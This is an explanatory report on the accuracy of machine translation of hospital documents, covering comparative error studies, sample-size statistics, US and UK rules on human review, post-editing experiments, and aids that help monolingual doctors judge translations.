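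Newer kinds of translation system are not always more accurate. *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024) found that ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of Vietnamese sentences and Google Translate 10.6%. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no harmful errors in Vietnamese translations by ChatGPT-4, Google Translate or Microsoft Copilot. In Albanian and Portuguese combined, Copilot and Google Translate each produced three translations with potentially harmful content, and ChatGPT-4 produced none. The three tools' mean scores were 3.60, 3.50 and 3.79, and the differences were not statistically significant. However, the study used only four short instructions.

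For Tetun, spoken in Timor-Leste, *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compared human and language-model translations of 100 medical texts. Raters gave both high marks, but the human versions scored significantly higher for medical accuracy.

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer ones probably make fewer errors, but a hospital can only learn how many fewer, and in which languages, by repeating the test with the version it intends to use.

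### What professional translators get wrong

Software's error rate is hard to interpret without the error rate of the people it would replace. Martos and colleagues give the most useful comparison, because the same grader marked the machine and human versions of each passage without knowing which was which. They tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system. The hospital's informatics leaders had preferred it to a language model because they feared the model would invent content.

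The table gives the share of passages, and of whole instruction sheets, with at least one error that could affect care.

| Language | Passages, machine | Passages, professional | Sheets, machine | Sheets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

More than half of the professionally translated Chinese sheets contained such an error, which is startling. Strict graders and a low bar for what counts as an error may explain some of this, but they would raise the rates for both machine and professional translations, so the gap between the two is more trustworthy than either rate alone. The Spanish passages show no gap. Among the Spanish sheets, 8 of 34 machine translations and 4 of 34 professional ones contained such an error, but with so few sheets,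 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Smaller studies also found potentially harmful mistakes in professional translations. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Translate for Diabetes Education Material*, a professional's Spanish translation of one sentence could have had a negative effect on patients, and the professional did not do significantly better than Google Translate overall.

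The software in Seattle did not always improve when given more of the hospital's own material. The team added 1,917 professionally translated Spanish documents, 433 Vietnamese and 216 Chinese. Bilingual staff then compared translations of two instructions per language from before and after the addition, and preferred the later version only in Vietnamese. The vendor offered no way to add documents in Somali, the language with the worst results.

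### Translating into English

All of these studies tested translation from English into the patient's language. Hospitals also need translation into English, for messages from patients and records from abroad. The Santa Clarita Valley Signal, a Californian newspaper, reports much lower accuracy into English (36% to 76%) than out of English (83% to 97.8%), and attributes the figures to "a systematic review of AI translation in clinical settings". It does not name the review, so it is unclear which languages or systems the figures cover, how old they are, or whether the same studies tested both directions. If different studies tested each direction, the gap could come from harder texts or older software.

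*Language Translation Apps in Health Care Settings* describes a direct comparison of the two directions of translation, using Google Translate in a simulated consultation before an anaesthetic. The software correctly translated 72% of 24 English phrases into Mandarin and 67% of 13 Mandarin phrases into English. Each Mandarin phrase accounts for almost 8 percentage points of the second result, so the test is too small to confirm or rule out a large gap.

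Translations of patients' messages may contain more harmful errors, because patients write colloquially and make typing mistakes. In Khoong's study, both features of the English text were associated with more harmful errors in Chinese. A hospital that wants to translate patients' messages should treat this as a separate use and check translations of a sample of those messages.

### How many clean sentences are enough

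Even if raters find no harmful errors in a sample, the true rate may be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could plausibly be.

If the software makes a harmful error in a share p of sentences, the chance that one sentence is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent sentences are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

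(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital needs about 3,000 translated sentences with no harmful errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful errors is below 1 in 1,000. That is about 460 instruction sheets of the length Khoong studied, and the hospital needs another 460 for each additional language.

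None of the studies above came close. The Boston test found no unacceptable translations among 100 Spanish sheets. That is a good result, but the upper bound is still 3%, or about one sheet in 34. ChatGPT-4's clean record in Wu's study is based on only 12 translations. The rule of three is rough for samples this small. The exact upper bound is 22% overall and 53% for each of the three languages, which had four translations each.

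The required sample is usually larger than 3,000 sentences. One harmful error in the sample raises the number needed to about 4,750. If raters catch only 80% of harmful errors, a sample in which they find none must contain 3,750 sentences to support the same claim. The formula also assumes that the sentences are independent, but 27 of the 34 Seattle sheets came entirely from templates, and checking the same template sentence 50 times adds little information beyond the first check. When the vendor updates the model, the old sample no longer measures the software the hospital uses.

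Showing that a system is bad takes far less work than showing that it is good. In Seattle, 136 of the 148 passages machine-translated into Somali had an error that could affect care, and a rater would have seen the problem within the first ten. It makes sense to test a few dozen sentences in every language first, drop the languages that fail, and collect large samples only for those that might pass. A hospital that already pays reviewers to read every sheet can build up a large sample over months if separate raters grade the raw machine output.

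### Reports of errors after use

Even if 3,000 translated sentences contain no errors, some errors could still occur once in every 10,000 sentences, and a busy hospital will eventually issue 10,000. The hospital then depends on someone noticing and reporting the error. Briva-Iglesias lists incident reporting, along with auditing and clear responsibility, as part of the safety culture that translation software needs.

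In the US, hospitals can send such reports to ECRI, a non-profit patient-safety organisation that extended its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*, healthcare providers can use the network to report AI-related risks, which would seem to include harmful machine translations. This could be particularly useful for less common languages, where one hospital may see a given mistake only once and be unable to tell whether it is part of a pattern.

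Such reports cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many translations were made in total and many mistranslations go unnoticed, both on the ward and at home. The reporting channel is also for providers, but the person most likely to spot a mistake is a bilingual relative at home. Khoong and colleagues recommended giving patients the English text along with the translation and a warning that a machine produced it. That relative could then at least compare the two texts and call the ward.

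To be useful to another hospital, a report needs to include the original sentence, the translation, the language, and the name and version of the software.

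## Deciding which translations need human review

A hospital that has measured its software's errors still has to decide which translations a person will check. The hospital produces too many texts to check them all, and mistakes in some, such as menus, would rarely hurt anyone.

### Stakes and reliance

Lucas Nunes Vieira, who researches translation in public services, sorts uses of machine translation on a grid by how much is at stake in the communication and how far people rely on the software to understand each other.

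| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **High reliance** | Directing a visitor who speaks no English to the X-ray department | Giving a patient dosing instructions that nobody present can check |
| **Low reliance** | Small talk with a patient who knows some English | Translating a letter that bilingual staff check before posting |

Translations are dangerous when the stakes are high and people rely on them heavily, because an error can do serious harm and nothing else in the exchange is likely to reveal it. A visitor given wrong directions soon asks someone else, but a patient whose translated instructions wrongly tell her to keep taking a drug has no reason to ask. When people rely less on the translation, a gesture, some shared English or a bilingual colleague may expose the mistake. Human review reduces reliance on the automated translation but does not change the stakes.

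Even limited use of translation software can be risky. Some social workers used it to double-check interpreters they did not trust, which Vieira considers precarious because the software is unlikely to be safer than a qualified interpreter. Others use it only for words a patient can't follow in English, which are often the words it is most likely to get wrong.

A conversation can also move from one quadrant to another. In *AI Translation in Critical Services*, Vieira quotes a hospital food service assistant who uses translation apps to find out what patients would like to eat. If the conversation turns to allergies, a mistranslation could make someone seriously ill.

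Vieira also asks how often a text changes, how urgently people need it, how many will read it and whether it may have legal force. Professional translation is worthwhile for a leaflet that stays the same for years and reaches thousands of patients, but it takes too long for an unexpected question on a night ward.

The grid doesn't account for how often the software is wrong in a given language. An error in a discharge sheet can do as much harm in Spanish as in Somali, but the software tested in Seattle was far less safe in Somali. A hospital therefore needs its own data on the software's error rate in each language, as well as the grid.

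### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes. A US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) regulation, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (in eCFR, the online federal rulebook), applies the ban to patients with limited English. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, says the regulation covers virtually every organisation in the health system.

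A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any one of these conditions holds:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a qualified translator has demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, can translate accurately and impartially, including any specialist terms the text needs, and follows accepted ethical principles for translators. The definition doesn't mention a certificate. A separate definition, for qualified bilingual staff, covers only spoken communication, so a nurse whom the hospital has approved to talk to patients in Spanish is not automatically qualified to review a Spanish discharge sheet.

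While preparing the 2024 version of the regulation, HHS declined a request to require human review of all machine translation. As the National Law Review points out, many hospital documents meet at least one of the conditions for review anyway.

In an emergency, the regulation lets an unqualified adult, or even a child, interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives to confirm or add to what they said, but it has no emergency exception for machine translation. HHS's *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter sent to health organisations that December, takes a similar approach to software. In its example, an emergency medical technician who has no other way to communicate with a patient may use machine translation at once, but a qualified translator must check it "as soon as practicable".

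Checking a translation later can't undo a drug the technician has already given, although it could correct a mistranslated allergy before the next dose. The check requires a record of what the software translated, so an ambulance service needs an app that saves the text. The HHS letter only gives the department's reading of the law and does not bind the public.

### What federal policy has changed since 2025

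On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked a 2000 order on improving access to services for people with limited English (Federal Register, 2025) and told the Attorney General to withdraw the related guidance. The Justice Department withdrew it that April. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security withdrew its own guidance for the organisations it funds, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

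The requirement to review machine translation was still in the eCFR on 20 July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the Section 1557 regulation that dealt with gender identity in October 2025, but HHS (2026) has since confirmed that the other provisions remain in force. The December 2024 letter also appears to remain in effect, since HHS's *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192* (2026) does not include it among the documents that the department disavowed.

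Enforcement of language access may have weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin in federally funded programmes. On 24 July 2026, HHS removed liability under its Title VI regulations for policies that have a discriminatory effect but no discriminatory purpose, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. One such policy might be a hospital giving every patient the same English-only instructions. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already stopped patients from suing over such effects, so before the change only the government could act, according to the National Law Review.

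The Section 1557 regulation explicitly requires this review, so a hospital that ignores the requirement is violating the regulation, even though it is uncertain how actively HHS will pursue such hospitals. A 2026 report by the US Commission on Civil Rights listed overreliance on machine translation without clear quality controls among the obstacles to language access, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*.

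### Applying the rule to five hospital texts

The regulation does not list documents, so each hospital has to classify its own. A reasonable reading gives these results:

| Text | Conditions that apply | Human review of a machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria notice with opening hours | None | Not required |
| Appointment reminder with date, time and place | Possibly access | Unclear |
| Bill | Rights or benefits, technical language | Very probably required |
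| Medication instructions | Accuracy, technical or non-literal language, access | Required |
| Surgical consent form | All | Required |

The hospital can translate the cafeteria notice by machine, though HHS asks hospitals in its letter to warn patients that an unreviewed translation may contain errors. If the notice lists ingredients for people with allergies, accuracy is essential, so a translator must review it.

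A wrong date on the appointment reminder could make a patient miss a visit they have waited months for, which is arguably a loss of access. Many reminders also tell patients to fast or to stop a medicine beforehand, and those clearly need review. The simplest way to avoid deciding whether a reminder needs review is to have a translator produce it once as a template, into which the booking system inserts the date, time and place.

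A patient needs to understand from a bill how much they owe, when to pay, and how to dispute the charge or ask for financial help. Terms such as "deductible" are technical even to many English speakers. Bills are also well suited to templates, which would free reviewers to work on individual letters about disputed charges.

Medication instructions are harder to standardise because doctors often type them for one patient. A reviewer should see the whole instruction, because a filter that selects only sentences with medical terms could miss the error Khoong and colleagues graded as life-threatening. The mistranslated word was "hold", a common word that doctors use in a special sense.

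The standard wording of a consent form rarely changes, applies to many patients and has legal force, so there is little reason to use machine translation for it. The surgeon's description of a particular patient's operation and risks is different each time. If software translates that part, a person has to review the translation before the patient signs, because a later correction would come too late to inform the patient's decision.

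### Where the rule is unclear

Under the regulation, any one condition triggers review, so a text is exempt only if none of them applies. But HHS's own letter describes exempt texts as ones that are not critical, do not need accuracy "or" do not contain complex language. Read literally, that would exempt a plainly worded sentence about a dangerous dose. The "or" is probably careless drafting, and a hospital should follow the regulation, which is binding.

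The eCFR defines machine translation as automated translation that no qualified translator has assisted with or reviewed. This definition is also awkward because the regulation elsewhere requires a qualified translator whenever translation services are "required". Read strictly, these provisions could mean that a hospital may never issue an unreviewed translation of a text it has a duty to translate. The letter suggests otherwise, because it allows unreviewed translations of less important texts with a warning.

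In an earlier version of the rules, HHS wanted a translator to have checked an automated translation for accuracy "and edited it as needed", according to Slator, a news site for the language industry. The current regulation requires only that the translation be "reviewed". HHS surely still expects translators to correct errors they find, such as a wrong dose, but the regulation sets no standard for how thorough the review must be, so skimming the translation without comparing it to the English might count.

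Hospitals must also provide language help that is accurate and timely. A three-day review may make a discharge sheet accurate but too late to use. The regulation does not specify how to balance accuracy against speed. HHS wrote about emergencies involving ambulance crews, and it probably did not mean to include a crowded ward late at night.

Messages from patients are harder to sort than outgoing documents. Staff can read the English in an outgoing document, but they can't tell whether a message in Vietnamese concerns parking or chest pain until a person or software has translated it. Even then, a mistranslation could make an urgent message look trivial. A hospital could use software to decide which messages to read first and have a translator review anything that might be clinical, but this process could still miss some urgent messages.

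When HHS judges compliance, it gives substantial weight to the importance of the communication and considers how well the hospital's written procedures work. It makes sense for a hospital to record how it classified each type of text and why.

### A duty to review and a duty to disclose

Some states require hospitals to tell patients when they use AI. California's AB 3030 requires a disclaimer on AI-generated communications that no human has reviewed, and Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act requires disclosure when AI is used in health services or treatment, according to the National Law Review. Neither disclosure requirement makes a hospital review the AI's output. A California hospital that prints unreviewed machine-translated dosing instructions with a disclaimer could therefore satisfy AB 3030 and still break the federal rule.

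Telling patients that a machine translated their instructions leaves the checking to them. This can help a patient who has a bilingual relative or who can phone the ward and reach an interpreter. A patient with neither may disregard a correct instruction because they doubt it and can't check it. A professional should translate the warning itself, since a mistranslated warning won't protect patients. This costs little because the same translation can be reused.

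Another Californian bill, AB 1242, would have gone further than the federal rule in one respect. Under its definitions, machine output counts as a translation only if a qualified translator "reviews and appropriately revises" it before it reaches its audience, with no exception for simple texts or emergencies. However, the bill's duties would fall on the departments of the state's health and human services agency, not on hospitals generally. According to CalMatters' *AB 1242*, a committee held the bill under submission on 13 August 2026, which means that it did not send it on for a vote. The governor vetoed a related bill that would have made health insurers use qualified translators and interpreters, as CalMatters' *AB 843* records.

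### NHS guidance and what UK staff do

NHS England, which runs England's health service, focuses on who does the work rather than on the type of text. It advises staff to use professional interpreters with healthcare expertise, according to *When results matter* (Robertson, 2026), an article for the Institute of Translation and Interpreting, whose members sell such services. NHS guidelines also tell staff to avoid machine translation. This advice is easier to remember than the US conditions, but gives less help to someone who has no interpreter and must decide whether an app is good enough. Choosing a reviewer is also harder because the UK does not regulate the profession, so anyone can call themselves a translator.

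Many staff use machine translation anyway. In Vieira's survey of 2,520 UK professionals, conducted from February to April 2024 and cited by Carpuat and colleagues, a third (828 people) had used it at work. Some used it to tell patients when their taxi was coming. A pharmacy technician used it to explain doses after an operation, and a healthcare managing director used it to translate consent forms. Twenty-one of the 828 mentioned consent without being asked about it.

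Vieira's slides do not explain how he recruited the respondents, so the figure may not hold for UK public services as a whole. It also counts anyone who had ever used the software at work, whether once or every day. People may be reluctant to admit to a practice their employer discourages, which would make the true share higher. Those who had used the software were mostly very satisfied with it, but most could not read the languages they were translating into and would not have noticed a mistake in a fluent translation.

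Respondents gave practical reasons. An emergency doctor said it could take ten minutes just to find a cordless phone on which to call an interpreter. A counsellor had several times waited for interpreters who never came. Vieira also describes a social worker called to an arrest at a parent's home, where finding a telephone interpreter takes 30 to 40 minutes. (Police use raises legal questions of its own.)

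Some patients prefer translation software to an interpreter. A sexual health adviser offered a telephone interpreter to a man who was confused about when to test for infections, but he asked for Google Translate instead. US patients may also refuse an interpreter, because the eCFR rule does not require anyone to accept language help. The rule does not address whether the hospital must still have a translator review the software's output after a patient refuses.

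If staff were told to stop using the software, the emergency doctor would still have no phone to call an interpreter. A hospital could put a working interpreter line in every department and give staff professional translations of the sentences they use most. That would still leave a gap for languages with few interpreters, and Vieira notes that the software is also more likely to fail in these languages.

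## Checking a written translation before it is used

When a hospital needs a translation checked, someone who reads both languages can compare what the patient will read with what the doctor wrote. Many wards have nobody like that on duty, so a doctor may have to judge a translation they can't read.

### Post-editing

Post-editing is the correction of a machine translation by someone who reads both languages. Editors usually see the two texts in parallel columns, with a sentence or short passage in each row. A careful editor reads the English first and works out what the patient is supposed to do. They then read the translation and check for the errors that do the most harm, such as a wrong dose or drug name, a missing or added "not", or a missing line. They look up terms they doubt and ask the writer about anything in the English that makes no sense. Finally, they read the translation without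 the English, as the patient will.

The order of reading matters because an editor who starts with a fluent translation may take the meaning from it and then skim the English for confirmation.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how many errors professional translators catch when they edit machine translations. Twenty-four translators, half working into Italian and half into Dutch, edited medical abstracts and social media posts. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors among 325 passages, or one for every 25 passages. The six translators who worked without hints corrected 44% of the planted errors.

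The editors often missed errors that read smoothly. Five of the six corrected a translated video-game title that should have stayed in English, a harmless error that looked odd on the page. Only three restored the missing "no" in a sentence that read well without it but should have reported no significant differences between diagnoses. Only one corrected a pair of swapped numbers.

The editors also left many of the software's errors in place. Other translators graded 148 of the passages before and after editing. Without hints, editing cut major mistranslations from 21 to 10 in Italian and from 25 to 18 in Dutch. These figures are rough, because only three editors per language worked without hints, and they had no glossary or spellchecker. A medical translator working on familiar discharge sheets might do better. Even so, a hospital shouldn't assume that a professional reviewer will catch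 nearly everything.

The fastest Dutch editors processed more than 300 characters a minute, or about 3,000 English words an hour. At that pace, a 300-word sheet takes six minutes. Most editors were slower. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between an editor's speed and how much the text improved, so a slow reviewer is not necessarily careful.

The other 18 editors saw highlights on words that might be wrong. Some highlights came from software, and others marked words that earlier editors had changed. These editors corrected 60% to 63% of the planted errors. But when software highlighted the passage with the missing "no" for 12 editors, only five corrected it.

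Most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". Two-thirds of those who used highlights worked more slowly on the medical texts, some at half their usual speed. The researchers suspect that highlighted medical terms prompted time-consuming searches. A hospital considering such a tool should test it with planted errors, because editors' opinions may not reflect how much it helps.

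Editors can also damage a correct translation. In a small check of Slovak translations, *skLEP* (2025) found that post-editing improved 28 of 30 items, but an unnecessary edit made one acceptable translation worse. One case is too few to estimate how often editors do this.

### When to translate afresh

If the machine translation is bad enough, a translator should ignore it and translate directly from the English. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several translation systems on specialised texts. When professional translators edited the output, worse machine translations led to worse finished texts. A second group of editors, who were language-technology experts, did not show this effect with the weakest system, so the effect may depend on who does the editing.

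A hospital can estimate how good its post-editors would have to be. Let m be the share of machine-translated passages with an error that could affect care, and h the share for translations that professionals write from scratch. If post-editors introduce no errors, their work is safer than a fresh translation only when they fully correct more than this share of the faulty passages:

1 − h/m

In Seattle, 92% of the machine-translated Somali passages and 13% of the professional ones had such an error. Post-editors would need to repair 86% of the faulty machine-translated passages to match the professionals, compared with 66% for Vietnamese and 62% for Chinese. In Spanish both rates were 7%, so repairing any of the faulty passages would give post-editing a lower error rate than professional translation.

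Post-editors would probably catch a larger share of the errors in the Somali text than post-editors did in the QE4PE experiment, because errors are easier to find when they are common. But someone who has to repair nine passages in ten is doing most of a translator's work while working from a misleading draft. It makes more sense to translate Somali from scratch until the software improves, and to use post-editing only for languages in which most passages need no change.

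### Four aids for someone who can't read the translation

A doctor who reads only English can't correct a machine-translated Chinese discharge sheet and can only decide whether to give it to the patient. Several kinds of software can help with that decision, and one sentence from the experiment by Mehandru and colleagues shows how each works.

The English instructions were for a patient with epilepsy who had been having seizures despite treatment. The patient was to resume two drugs, zonisamide and carbamazepine, with a "1 week of clonazepam bridge", a short course of a third drug for protection in the meantime. When a person translated Google's Chinese version back into English, the diagnosis came out as "seizure of seizure" and the last drug as "Clonazepam-am-bridge". Bilingual physicians graded Google's translation as life-threatening.

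*Quality estimation* gives the doctor a rating of the translation. The experiment used COMET-QE, a neural network trained on people's judgements of other translations, which takes the English and Chinese texts and produces a score between −1 and 1. Few doctors would know how to interpret a score of 0.09, so the researchers converted the scores into three labels, setting the cut-offs from a bilingual physician's judgements of 125 other sentences. A score above 0.101 meant that the translation was consistent with the original, a score between 0.072 and 0.101 meant that it kept most of the meaning, and a score below 0.072 meant that it kept only some. The seizure sentence got the lowest label. From this the doctor could tell that the translation shouldn't be trusted, but not whether the problem was the diagnosis, a drug or the grammar.

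With *backtranslation*, software translates the Chinese back into English and the doctor compares the two English texts. If the result resembled the human rendering, the doctor would see "seizure of seizure" at once. However, the second translation can add its own errors and make a good Chinese sentence look bad. It can also hide errors. If the Chinese used the word for a bridge over a river, the software would translate it back as "bridge", and the doctor would not notice that the phrase means nothing to the patient.

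*Error highlights* mark suspect words in the translation, often in different colours for minor and serious errors. In the seizure sentence, they might mark the Chinese words for the diagnosis and the third drug. A bilingual editor could go straight to those words, but a doctor who reads no Chinese would learn only that something in the sentence may be wrong.

*Question tables* break the comparison into smaller parts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, describe a method that works as follows:

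1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English sentence, and a second program removes any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions that the sentence answers, usually three or four.
3. The model answers each question from the original English.
4. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and the model answers the same questions from that text.
5. Software compares each pair of answers.

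The table below applies the method to the seizure sentence. The questions are invented, and the human translation of the Chinese replaces the backtranslation. The last column shows one of the measures Ki and colleagues tried, which is 1 when two answers contain the same words and 0 when they share none.

| Question | Answer from the English | Answer from the backtranslation | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
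| What is the diagnosis? | Epilepsy with breakthrough seizures | Seizure of seizure | 0 |
| Which two drugs should the patient resume? | Zonisamide and carbamazepine | Zonisamide and carbamazepine | 1 |
| How long should the patient take clonazepam? | 1 week | One week | 0.5 |

The doctor can see that the diagnosis is wrong and that the two main drugs are still correct. No question covered what the clonazepam was for, so the table does not show the nonsense about the bridge. The overlap measure also marks down "one" because it does not match "1". The sentence's overall score is 0.5, the average of the last column. This score does not show which answer failed, so doctors should see the answers as well.

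Ki and colleagues first tested the method on COVID-19 texts into which a language model had inserted errors. Word overlap averaged 0.50 for translations with altered meanings and 0.82 for those with only spelling mistakes. The gap was much smaller for errors that translation systems had made in biomedical texts. Overlap there averaged 0.69 for translations with critical errors and 0.74 for those with at most trivial ones.

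When the researchers used the scores to accept or reject the biomedical translations, 76% of the decisions matched those based on professional translators' error annotations. Decisions based on the similarity between the original and its backtranslation matched 69% of the time, and those based on the other estimators matched 60% to 64% of the time. The method often missed changes of degree, such as "small" becoming "very small". In a discharge sheet, a change like that could affect whether a parent brings a child back to hospital.

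### What 65 physicians decided

Mehandru and colleagues tested two of these aids on 65 physicians who worked or trained in the US and knew no Chinese. Nearly a third used Google Translate at least monthly when writing discharge instructions. The researchers took 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions and translated them with the Google Translate of the time. Bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate.

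The physicians first saw each sentence with its Chinese translation and no help. They decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then went through the same sentences with help: 30 of them saw the quality-estimation labels, and 35 saw backtranslations. The researchers told everyone to ignore legal concerns and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient.

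The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy. A right decision counts as the physician's confidence divided by 5, and a wrong one counts as minus that amount. The score is the average over all sentences, expressed as a percentage, and can range from −100 to 100. A physician who is always fully confident and right 60% of the time scores 20.

Quality estimation raised this score from 11.2 to 19.6. Backtranslation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But physicians with backtranslations did far better on the sentences that could hurt someone. The table gives the share in each group who made the right decision on six of these sentences.

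| English sentence | Clinical risk of the translation | With backtranslation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Why the patient fainted | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
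| Painkiller causes drowsiness, so don't drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

The estimator's mistakes explain much of the difference. It labelled two of the nine risky translations as consistent with the original, and both of the high-risk ones as keeping most of the meaning. A physician who believed that second label would have handed over the antibiotic instruction. Physicians who saw the backtranslation could judge the wording themselves.

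Backtranslation exposed dangerous errors without raising the overall score because all 28 sentences count equally and most of the translations were adequate. A physician who handed over every translation would have been right 54% of the time but caught no errors, while one who withheld every translation would have caught all the errors but been right only 46% of the time. Backtranslations are often awkward even when the Chinese is fine, which gives readers a reason to doubt good translations too. The gains and losses with backtranslation roughly cancelled out. Quality estimation made physicians more accurate and more confident about the adequate translations.

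Which aid is better therefore depends on what happens to a translation the doctor rejects. Backtranslation is better if a bilingual reviewer checks it, because a needless rejection takes some of the reviewer's time, while a missed error may kill a patient. If no reviewer is available, rejecting a good translation may leave the patient with English they can't read, so accepting good translations matters more. Even then, the estimator's record on the antibiotic instruction is a strong reason not to rely on its label alone. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids.

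Physicians preferred quality estimation to backtranslation, although it exposed fewer dangerous errors. They rated their confidence in using it in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for backtranslation. Many said they would most like a simple indication of whether a translation was correct, which is also the kind of help that is hardest for them to check.

Carpuat and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that gives another reason for caution about backtranslation. People wrote messages for translation into a language they didn't know. Seeing the backtranslation made them more confident in the translations but did not make the translations better.

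### Question tables compared with other aids

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared four aids for judging a translation. They recruited 73 English speakers in the US who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. Each person saw 20 sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual review first, and then decided again with one of the aids. One group received a language model's written explanation, which assessed the translation in one or two sentences.

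Bilingual annotators judged half of the translations safe to share. A language model had inserted errors into the other half, and most of these errors changed the meaning. The table gives the share of correct decisions, and its last two columns cover decisions made with the aid.

| Aid | Before the aid | With the aid | Good translations | Bad translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |
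| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Model's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |

The group using question tables had the highest final accuracy, but it had also started out ahead. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points in both this group and the backtranslation group, and the final difference between them could be due to chance. Since question tables require a backtranslation anyway, a hospital could start with backtranslation alone and add questions if its own tests show a benefit.

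Highlights helped least, and the improvement could be due to chance. They marked Spanish words that the participants could not read, which one participant called "so pointless". The same software did help the professional editors in the QE4PE experiment, who could read both texts. Highlights are therefore better suited to bilingual reviewers than to doctors.

The language model's explanations helped people spot bad translations nearly as well as question tables did, but made them more suspicious of good ones. The explanations also led people to change a correct decision to a wrong one in 13% of cases, more than any other aid did. Participants still rated them as helpful as backtranslations and question tables. A language model's confident prose may persuade people even when it is wrong.

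With every aid, people recognised good translations more reliably than bad ones, although the difference was small with explanations. Without help, they identified 51% of the bad translations, about as many as by chance. Even with question tables, they would have shared nearly a third of the bad translations. Participants had no medical training and took part through an online survey. Doctors checking their own instructions might do better because they know what the text should mean.

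### What changes when errors are rare

The translations in both experiments contained far more errors than a doctor would see in ordinary work. Nearly half of the Chinese translations were inadequate, and half of the Spanish ones were bad. With good software in a well-supported language, perhaps one sentence in 50 contains a harmful error. People tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, so doctors would probably catch a smaller share than these participants did.

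When harmful errors are rare, most rejected sentences can also be good ones. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sentences contain a harmful error, and that doctors with question tables perform as the participants did. They would reject about 14 of the 20 bad sentences and let 6 through, but they would also reject about 149 of the 980 good ones. Only about one rejected sentence in 12 would contain a harmful error, and doctors who kept seeing the reviewer find nothing to correct might soon stop sending sentences for review.

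This could still be a useful way to ration a reviewer's time. The reviewer would read 163 sentences instead of 1,000, and harmful errors would fall from 20 to about 6 if the reviewer caught every one in those 163. It would not satisfy the US rule for texts that need a qualified translator's review, because only the doctor, who cannot read the translation, would have checked the other 837 sentences. For those texts, the aids can help decide what the reviewer reads first.

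### Language models as checkers

A hospital could also ask a general language model to compare the English with the translation and list any errors. Researchers already use such models to score translations, often without a human translation for comparison. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests whether these scores can direct limited human review to the translations that most need it. The study uses English translations of texts in Pali, a classical Indian language. Because language models are known to be biased when they evaluate text, it checks their scores against 500 translations graded by hand.

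Language models that score translations are known to favor their own output. *MITRA-Swarm* (2026) describes a system for classical texts in which one language model scores the translations while the system is producing them. That model's scores were 1.9 to 6.8 points higher than a separate model's in all 12 conditions tested. Part of the gap may arise because a system guided by one model's scores tends to produce translations that model scores highly. The first model also made arithmetic mistakes, so that for 96% of the items its overall score did not match the errors it had listed.

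*M-GATE* (2026) found a much smaller effect when three small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared English sentences with versions that had been translated into another language and back. The judges only slightly preferred output from their own model family, and most of that preference came from the Google model. Because they compared English with English, they may have had fewer traces of their own style to recognise. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) suggests that the preference is stronger in languages with little training data, because a model uses a narrow set of phrases in them that it can recognise as its own. Hospitals most need an independent check in those languages, because they have the fewest bilingual reviewers for them.

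Checking with a different model should reduce this bias, but both models may still misread the source in the same way. If one model takes "hold your kidney medicine" to mean "keep taking it", another model trained on similar text may do the same. The second model would then approve the wrong translation even if it had no preference for the first model's output.

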